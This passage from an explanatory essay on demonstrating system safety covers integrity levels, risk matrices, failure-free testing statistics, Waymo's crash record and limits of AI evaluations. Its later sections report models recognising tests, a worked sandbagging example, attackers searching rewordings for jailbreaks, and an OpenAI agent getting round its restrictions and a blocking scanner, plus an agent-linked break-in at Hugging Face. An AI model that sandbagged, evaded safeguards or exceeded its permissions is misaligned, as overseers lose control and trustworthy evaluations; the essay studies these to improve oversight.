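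McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, looked for evidence that risk varies with integrity level. He found no support for the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive. One reason to doubt the assumption is that, according to Short, the European railway software standard prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and for SIL 1 as for SIL 2, although the target failure rates at adjacent levels differ by a factor of ten.

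The number of faults also depends on a program's size. Bishop says good commercial practice leaves about 3 faults in every 1,000 lines of code. The same team using the same methods might therefore leave 3 faults in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program, yet both would have the same integrity level.

Bishop also gives figures from a real project whose process complied with SIL 1. The program had 200,000 lines of new code, and its developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. He estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. To convert remaining faults into a failure rate, he used a bound that he had derived with Robin Bloomfield. Suppose that testers run the software for T hours in realistic conditions and fix every fault that causes a failure. A fault that causes frequent failures will almost certainly have come to light, and one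 that causes very rare failures adds little risk. The worst fault to have left in the program is one that causes a failure about once in T hours, and even this adds no more than 1/(eT) to the expected failure rate, where e is about 2.718. With N dangerous faults at the start of the test, the rate afterwards is therefore at most

N/(eT).

The project's final test lasted 1,060 hours. If the software had one or two dangerous faults, the worst-case bound is one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The software may have been better than this bound, and it then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even an estimate that Bishop calls unjustifiably favourable was only 14,000 hours. The plant was still safe enough because it had other protection against the software's failures.

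Bishop's formula also partly supports the levels. After 10,000 hours of testing, software meets the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour if N is at most 2.718 × 10⁻⁵ × 10,000, or 0.27. Read as a probability, this means there must be at least a 73% chance that the program had no dangerous faults. For SIL 4 the chance must be 99.97%. Each step up requires ten times fewer dangerous faults, which partly justifies the steep increase in rigour. But nobody can say with confidence how far each additional method reduces the number of faults.

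Short tried to test the levels against experience. He added up the operating hours of the SIL 4 railway equipment he could find figures for, which were train-borne control units and four makes of interlocking (equipment that prevents signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes). The total was about 710 million hours, and he knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure in that time. To get a cautious rate, he assumed there had been one, which gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

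A SIL, however, concerns unsafe failures, and most of these cause no accident. British trains had passed red signals in a potentially dangerous way about 500 times for every resulting accident, so Short assumed between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per accident. This gave 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 range. He conjectured that the rate would fall to 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4, if he could include the many axle counters and trackside units for which he had no data.

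Short's figures are cautious upper estimates, so they do not show that SIL 4 equipment fails to meet its level. They also don't answer McDermid's question, because showing that the stricter methods made the difference would require a comparable count for equipment developed to SIL 2, and Short counted only SIL 4.

More rigorous development probably leaves fewer faults, but the factor of ten between levels is a target that nobody has confirmed for software. Habli and colleagues grant that a disciplined process makes its products, such as test results, more trustworthy. They want developers to add an explicit argument for why those results show that the software performs its safety functions. The level would then be one piece of evidence in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the levels AI developers set for their models may be analogous to SILs. They acknowledge "long-standing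 reservations" about SILs but think equivalent standards for AI are worth pursuing.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with probability on one side, severity on the other and a grade in each cell. Companies and public bodies use matrices to rank risks from terrorist threats to delays in road building, often with little data. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed them mathematically and found that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

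The error can occur even in a small hypothetical matrix where probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, each scale is split in two at 0.5, and risk is probability multiplied by severity.

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability 0.5 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Probability below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

A risk with probability 0.51 and severity 0.51 has a product of 0.26 and gets the top grade, "high". A risk with probability 0.49 and severity 0.99 has a product of 0.49, nearly twice as large, but gets "medium". The matrix also gives the same grade to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. A risk with probability 0.01 and severity 0.51 also gets "medium", though its product is about a hundredth of the second risk's. More rows and columns would make such errors smaller but not remove them, because risks of equal size lie along a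 curve on the chart and the cells have straight edges. Some cells will therefore always contain risks from both sides of the curve.

Risk matrices perform even worse when the more probable events tend to be milder, as they often are. Suppose the probability and severity of every risk on a list add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.35 and severity 0.40 gets "low", although its product, 0.14, is more than twice the 0.065 of a "medium" risk with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10. Every "low" risk on this list is at least as large as every "medium" one, so a manager who tackled the "medium" risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox describes matrices as "worse than useless" in cases like this.

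Krisper repeats an example in which Cox and his colleagues applied a matrix from an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both fall in the top frequency class, but the ten-pound spill gets a higher severity class, so the matrix grades that leak "high" and the other "medium". Yet the leak graded "medium" loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the other.

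Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. He also pointed out that different people may give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to decide for themselves how to classify an uncertain consequence.

Some organisations number the rows and columns and multiply the numbers to score each risk. If the ranks run from 1 to 5, a very probable but very mild risk scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a risk in the middle of both scales scores 3 × 3 = 9. If the ranks double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), both risks score 16. Krisper objects that the numbers are only labels for ordered classes, and that multiplying labels has no defined meaning.

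Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends matrices, though he accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He values them for getting people in a workshop to discuss risks, sometimes more than for the rating itself, and for drawing decision-makers' attention to the highest priorities. He also argues that the critics' findings are mostly valid within the scope of their studies, but that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from the information people put into it is a poor way to judge how matrices perform in practice.

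This is a reasonable defence of matrices as a screening tool, provided that every risk graded above "low" is studied further. In the invented matrix, a "low" risk always has a product below 0.25 and a "high" risk always has one of at least 0.25, so a "low" risk is never larger than a "high" one. A "medium" risk can have any product from 0 to almost 0.5. A company that studies everything above "low" will waste time on some trivial risks but will miss nothing of 0.25 or more. If it studies only the "high" risks, it will miss the one with a product of 0.49. Under either rule, the company can use the grade only to select risks for closer study, and someone still has to estimate those risks before deciding whether to accept them.

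### When an estimate spans several grades

In practice, an analyst may know only that a risk's probability and severity each lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Their product could then be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.49. In the invented matrix this risk could be "low", "medium" or "high", but the analyst can enter only one grade on the form.

The same thing happens with integrity levels, and the grade that seems most natural can be too favourable. Take an invented shutdown function. Its analysts think there is a 30% chance that it fails on about 1 demand in 200 (SIL 2), a 40% chance that it fails on 1 in 2,000 (SIL 3), and a 30% chance that it fails on 1 in 20,000 (SIL 4). SIL 3 is the most probable grade as well as the middle one, so they report SIL 3. But the probability that the function fails on its next demand is the average over all three possibilities:

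0.3 × 1/200 + 0.4 × 1/2,000 + 0.3 × 1/20,000 ≈ 1/580.

That is in the SIL 2 range, and more than three times the 1 in 2,000 that the analysts thought most probable. Almost all of the average comes from the worst possibility. A second function, which long testing has shown to fail on between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 3,000 demands, would also get SIL 3. A reader who saw only the two grades could not tell that the second function was well understood and the first had a 30% chance of being ten times worse than expected.

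The person choosing the grade may also benefit from a lower one. Krisper says that moving a borderline case from ASIL D to C halves a car maker's development effort. If the evidence permits either grade, the developer can choose the lower one without stating anything false.

Krisper proposes abandoning the classes and carrying ranges and probability distributions through the whole analysis, so that the uncertainty is still visible at the end. This works for valves, but new software may lack the data needed to estimate a distribution. Abrahamsen and Røed (2010), in *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements*, propose replacing the purely quantitative check of a SIL with a partly qualitative one that accounts for uncertainty. An analyst could also report the range along with the grade, or require a guard band, which is a margin between the estimate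 and the boundary.

Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 of 1996 instead capped the reliability a developer could claim. According to Redmill, developers could not claim that a single SIL 4 function failed less often than the "remote" class, however reliable they believed it to be. A developer who needed to reduce the likelihood of a potentially catastrophic accident from "probable" to "improbable", one class below "remote", therefore had to add a second safety function.

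## How much testing a numerical claim needs

Defence Standard 00-56 capped the reliability that a developer could claim. A statistical reason for such a cap is that a lower claimed failure rate takes more trials to support, and the number needed soon exceeds what anyone can run.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and no trial influences another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

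(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system has probability p of failing each independent trial, its chance of passing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%, and it is smaller for a system that fails more often. Testers who have run 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, when p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

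The clamp in the hypothetical infusion pump should fail less than once in 10,000 uses, so its manufacturer needs about 30,000 closures without a failure. A machine that closes a clamp every ten seconds could finish in three and a half days. The criterion for the whole pump is one serious injury in a million infusions. Testing that directly would take 3 million infusions into real patients without a serious injury, so the manufacturer tests the clamp and calculates the injury rate for the whole pump.

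A failure during the test does not rule out the claim, but it increases the number of trials needed. To support "below 1 in 1,000" at the same confidence, testers need about 4,700 trials if they see one failure and 6,300 if they see two.

### Rates too small to test

Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for 10 billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they report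 that testing budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

Testers can run some systems faster than they would run in use. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same requirement takes 1.3 years to test. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers save no time, and systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. Someone also has to check whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. Checking is especially hard for language models. A company can generate millions of answers a day, but it needs another model to grade them, and the grader may make mistakes more often than the first model does harm.

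Testing would still take too long if developers fixed each fault they found and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have reached the required rate after 23 fixes. But each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the one before, and the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years to find. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault would have ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

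Having separate teams write several versions of the software and combining the versions' outputs by vote does not solve the problem either. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm this independence by experiment, because the joint failures would be too rare to observe.

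Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that their paper was prompted by a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in some safety-critical systems. The original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), argues that such requirements are often beyond the state of the art, more often because nobody can demonstrate that a product meets them than because nobody can build one that does. Even a good record proves little about the distant future. If testers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat all rates as equally likely, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

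According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the main standard for safety functions, recommends statistical testing most strongly for software at SIL 4, its highest integrity level, but concedes elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Whether the advice is practical depends on how often the function operates. A shutdown function at the lower edge of SIL 4 is allowed to fail on one demand in 10,000, which can feasibly be checked with 30,000 simulated demands. If the function is in constant use, it is allowed one failure in 100 million hours, and confirming that would take 34,000 years.

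### Wrong passes and wrong failures

A test with a pass mark can let through a bad system or reject a good one. Suppose a regulator wants to exclude systems that fail 1% of the time, and requires 300 trials with no failures. A system with a 1% failure rate passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. A system with a 0.1% failure rate passes with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, so the test rejects it 26% of the time. To reduce both errors, the regulator must run more trials, and can then allow a few failures.

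| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a 1% system passes | Chance that a 0.1% system is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 630 | 2 | 5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 0.4% |

Systems with failure rates between these two get less predictable results. One that fails 0.5% of the time passes the 300-trial test about 22% of the time, so two identical copies could easily get different verdicts.

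A 95% confidence level means that a bad system has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The share of passing systems that are bad can be much higher, because it also depends on how many bad systems are submitted. Suppose developers submit 100 systems for the 300-trial test, of which 90 are bad and fail 1% of the time, and ten are good and fail 0.1% of the time. On average, about 4.4 of the bad systems and 7.4 of the good ones pass, so about 37% of the systems that pass are bad. If most of the submitted systems had been good, that share would have been much smaller.

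### Trials that count for less

The formula assumes independent trials, and tests of language models often violate this assumption. A benchmark writer may produce 3,000 questions by making 30 versions of each of 100 templates, changing only the names and numbers. If a model that handles one version of a template always handles the other 29, the test amounts to 100 trials, and a perfect score supports a failure rate below 3%, not below 0.1%. If the correlation between questions from the same template is only 0.1, the usual rough correction divides 3,000 by 1 + 29 × 0.1, which gives about 770 effective trials and a limit of about 0.4%.

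*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) provides evidence that failures do cluster in this way. The researchers ran language models on every possible way of filling in certain question templates, and a small set of values accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures. The rule of three still holds, however tightly failures cluster, if testers draw each question at random from those that users will send. It does not hold when the test consists of variations on a few questions, or when the test's writers never thought of the kind of question on which the model fails (the next section covers unrepresentative tests).

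Repeated attempts also weaken a test. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test on one attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If the developer reports only the pass, readers can't tell that there were other attempts. Reporting every attempt and judging all the trials together solves this, because the system would show about 30 failures in 3,000 trials.

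Developers usually change the system between attempts. A fix may remove the fault that caused the last failure but introduce another, so developers can conclude little for certain about the new version from trials of the old one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that evidence for a reliability claim come from the same version of the software. If a company updates its product every few weeks, each version may run too briefly to support a strict claim. Growth models, which fit a trend across versions, can help developers plan tests. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted them to 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's self-driving cars, and recommend them for planning once their predictions have been checked and recalibrated.

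### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a system before the first trial, such as how its developers worked and what analysis of the design found. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use this knowledge to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates, then adjust them according to how probable the test results would be at each rate. This requires a complete starting distribution, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls unrealistic to expect. An assessor who chooses a distribution for convenience may make the result too optimistic without noticing.

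Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails on at most 1 trial in 10,000, and wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Many starting distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After n trials without a failure, the worst case is that the good system fails exactly once in 10,000 trials and the bad system only just exceeds 1 in 1,000, where tests are least likely to expose it. The probability that the claim is true is then at least

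0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 830 trials. The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives the following numbers.

| Starting confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% or more | 0 |

A well-founded starting belief can therefore replace most of the testing, while a sceptical assessor may need more than the 3,000 trials that the rule of three requires. (The 95% in the rule of three limits how often a bad system would pass, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this system meets the claim, given the starting belief.) An assessor who should have started at 50% but wrote down 90% would stop after 830 trials, when the justified confidence is only 68%. In the last row of the table, the claim depends entirely on the starting belief.

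The assessor must also start with a belief about a stricter rate than the one claimed. If the assessor is 90% confident only in the claim itself, that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, then in the worst case the good system's rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the bad system's is barely higher. No number of trials can distinguish the two, so the confidence stays at 90%.

Researchers developed these methods partly for self-driving cars, where a purely statistical approach requires infeasible mileage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that prior knowledge can make some claims practical to support, but other targets will remain too strict to verify. For example, an assessor who is already 90% confident of a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would still need about 95,000 years of operation without failure to be 95% confident of meeting aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹.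 In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) also drop the assumption that trials are independent. Their assessor must also state how confident they are that a failure makes the next failure more likely, or less likely.

A sound basis for the 90% is hard to find for a new language model. Previous models from the same developer are some guide, but the new model may have abilities they lacked.

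### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million requests will do so about once a day if it receives a million requests a day. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than this would take about 3 million test answers, all correctly judged harmless. Researchers have looked for ways to get more information from fewer tests.

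Testers can estimate how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to a single question. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same question 9,999 times and give dangerous instructions once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

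Sampling 10,000 answers per question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, a harmful answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights and uses another model to classify answers as harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

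They also found that a precise estimate for one wording of a question is little help in estimating the risk for another. They had a language model rewrite each question in 25 harmless-looking ways. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of these rewordings.

Developers must extrapolate from a set of test questions to all the questions that users will ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), many of them at Anthropic, proposed a method that uses only the test questions most likely to produce a harmful answer. They transform each question's probability p of producing one into the score −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score higher,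 fit a straight line and extend it. If the worst question's probability is written as a power of ten, the line implies that the size of the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 questions would probably see no harmful answer, yet could forecast that the worst question in 100,000 would produce one about one time in ten.

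Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

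In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers and don't adapt to the model's refusals, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. A safety case that relied on the method for billions of queries would need the line to stay straight well beyond the range they checked.

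Later work gives reason to doubt that it does. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in a dataset, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They separate the error into three parts. The first is noise from having few points on the line, usually ten, which makes the forecast slightly too high on average. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the true line bends upward. The third arises when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. In their example, one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain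 none of these, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about a hundred.

No forecasting method can correct for the missing kind of prompt if the common prompts carry no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst scores fall on the line. This cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 on artificial tasks. A gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about 3 on the real toxic prompts. They acknowledge that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the risk.

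Angell and colleagues report that their extrapolation reliably predicted the worst case on unseen questions. But they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into a test group and a deployment group, so nearly every question in the deployment group had another version in the test group. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests, but not about new kinds of request.

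Analysts can also mislead themselves when they estimate tail shape, which is how quickly extreme values become rarer. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) identifies three causes of false findings: too few extreme values, scores with a fixed maximum, and choosing the cut-off for "extreme" after trying several. In a comparison of four models' toxic outputs, under a protocol fixed in advance to catch these errors, tail shape added no information beyond simpler statistics.

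These forecasts are still more useful than a count of zero failures, because a developer can use them to spot a risk before any harm appears. A forecast of high risk is a good reason to hold a model back, but a low one is weaker evidence because it will be too low if the tests left out a kind of prompt.

### Automated driving

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a company trying to establish the safety of complex software by counting. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure bound to deaths. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would need

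3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Commercial services that carry paying passengers have since made such distances possible. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

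| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Chance cannot explain results like these. Even for the smallest count, 3 against 58, the true rate is at most about 15% of the human one at 95% confidence, if the human figure is right. Waymo could show this with far fewer miles than it would need to prove a claim about deaths, because injuries are more common and the difference is large.

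The human figures are harder to establish than Waymo's. Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal road safety agency, while human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this underreporting when it compares all injury crashes but not when it compares serious-injury crashes, so the second comparison probably understates its advantage. It adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and the comparison excludes motorways. None of its cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The data therefore support a claim about driving on these streets but not about driving in general.

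Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national average RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of 95% confidence. Reaching that confidence would take about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place. The serious-injury result makes a lower death rate likely, but only if the remaining crashes are not unusually deadly. In Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

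Most of these comparisons also pool data from every software release since the service began. Waymo defends pooling as common practice in vehicle safety research and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Its figures are therefore good evidence about the programme as a whole, but a fault in last week's release would hardly affect them.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to "safer than a human driver" as a criterion, even where the statistics are sound. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it is a low standard. An average can also hide a transfer of risk, for example if cars protected their passengers better but hit more pedestrians. He also argues that a good overall record should not excuse a company whose car drives in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. And a company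 must decide whether to deploy its cars before they have driven enough miles for it to know how many people they will kill.

Waymo's figures partly resolve the concern about transferred risk, since injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The choice of comparison is harder to fix. Waymo's collision-avoidance research compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger, but the company cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The objection about negligence concerns what a company owes to the people around its cars, so it cannot be resolved by driving more miles.

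Waymo decides whether each release is "safe enough" before the release, using its own acceptance criteria and a safety case, not the crash comparison. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the process worked.

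## Why an AI test score may not measure the risk being limited

Waymo's crash figures come from the streets where its cars carry passengers, so its trials are also its real use. The developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it based on tests written before the public has used it. The statistics of failure-free trials assume that tests resemble real use, but for AI models this assumption can fail in several ways.

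### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A model that gets one attempt and no tools may fail a task it could do with a better prompt, a hundred attempts and a computer to work on. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will. The model then seems weaker than it is, which is dangerous because it may have crossed a capability threshold without the test showing it.

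*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured one such shortfall. It tested how well language models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use by asking them questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well on one model and used the same five for all the others. Li and colleagues instead chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, by trying every combination on a fifth of the transcripts.

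The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The fixed questions understated the models' ability by up to 0.08, though hardly at all for GPT-5.4, and an evaluator could not have known in advance which models they would suit. Some questions that worked well on one model did little better than guesswork on another.

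Better elicitation raises the known lower limit on what a model can do. But a developer who claims that a model is below a capability threshold needs an upper limit, which prompting alone cannot establish.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li and colleagues measured it in 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89 with questions chosen for each model. The newest model from each of three large developers scored highest in its family. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found a sharper contrast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where they asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of these judgements seemed to rest on obvious cues, such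 as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual because someone is checking, or worse if it infers that nothing real is at stake. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model must score below 50% to pass as safe, and it can do 60% of the tasks. If it deliberately fails half of the tasks it can do, it scores 30% and passes.

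The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore probably depended on recognising them, although the suppressed features may have had other functions too.

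In open models, however, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it examined the change in behaviour closely in only one model. How a model classifies the test may matter more. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning treated them as tests of its ability than when it treated them as tests of its limits.

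An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by looking up how "aware" the model is. Counting how often a model says it is being tested isn't enough either, because, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside organisation declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

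### Users who search for failures

Tests usually sample requests, while an attacker searches for one that works. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in 10,000 wordings of a forbidden request. Someone who tries one wording will almost certainly get a refusal, but someone whose software tries 10,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works. If that person posts it online, everyone who uses it may succeed, because every copy of the model has the same fault. The rate of harmful answers can then rise a thousandfold in a day without any change to the model.

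Angell and colleagues showed that even a short search, using only 25 rewordings of a question, can be effective. Developers hire people to attack their models before release, but the number of successful attacks depends on how skilled the attackers are and how long they try, so there is no obvious way to turn a count of zero into a failure rate. Ziosi and colleagues add that evaluators rarely involve representative numbers of people beyond basic exercises of this kind. They also cite studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs miss some risks.

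### Longer tasks

A model that answers questions has one chance per answer to do something wrong, while a model that works alone for days takes thousands of actions. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously harmful, the chance of at least one seriously harmful action would be 0.1% in a task of ten actions and 39% in a task of 5,000. This assumes the chance per action stays the same, and there is evidence that it does not.

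OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unsupervised for very long periods. When employees began using it in a limited, monitored way, they saw failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Earlier models that met a restriction usually stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to post publicly, and the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions to do so. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and got past a scanner that had blocked it, explaining to the user what it was doing.

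OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. A test of short tasks would not reveal this, however many it included. Individual actions could also look acceptable when the whole sequence was not, so a safeguard that approved or blocked one action at a time could miss the problem.

OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging evidence about the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew of, but replaying old incidents can't reveal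 much about new kinds.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected its own agents (models that take actions with software tools) with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the break-in began inside an evaluation of how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, which is a sound way to elicit their capabilities but makes the test more hazardous.

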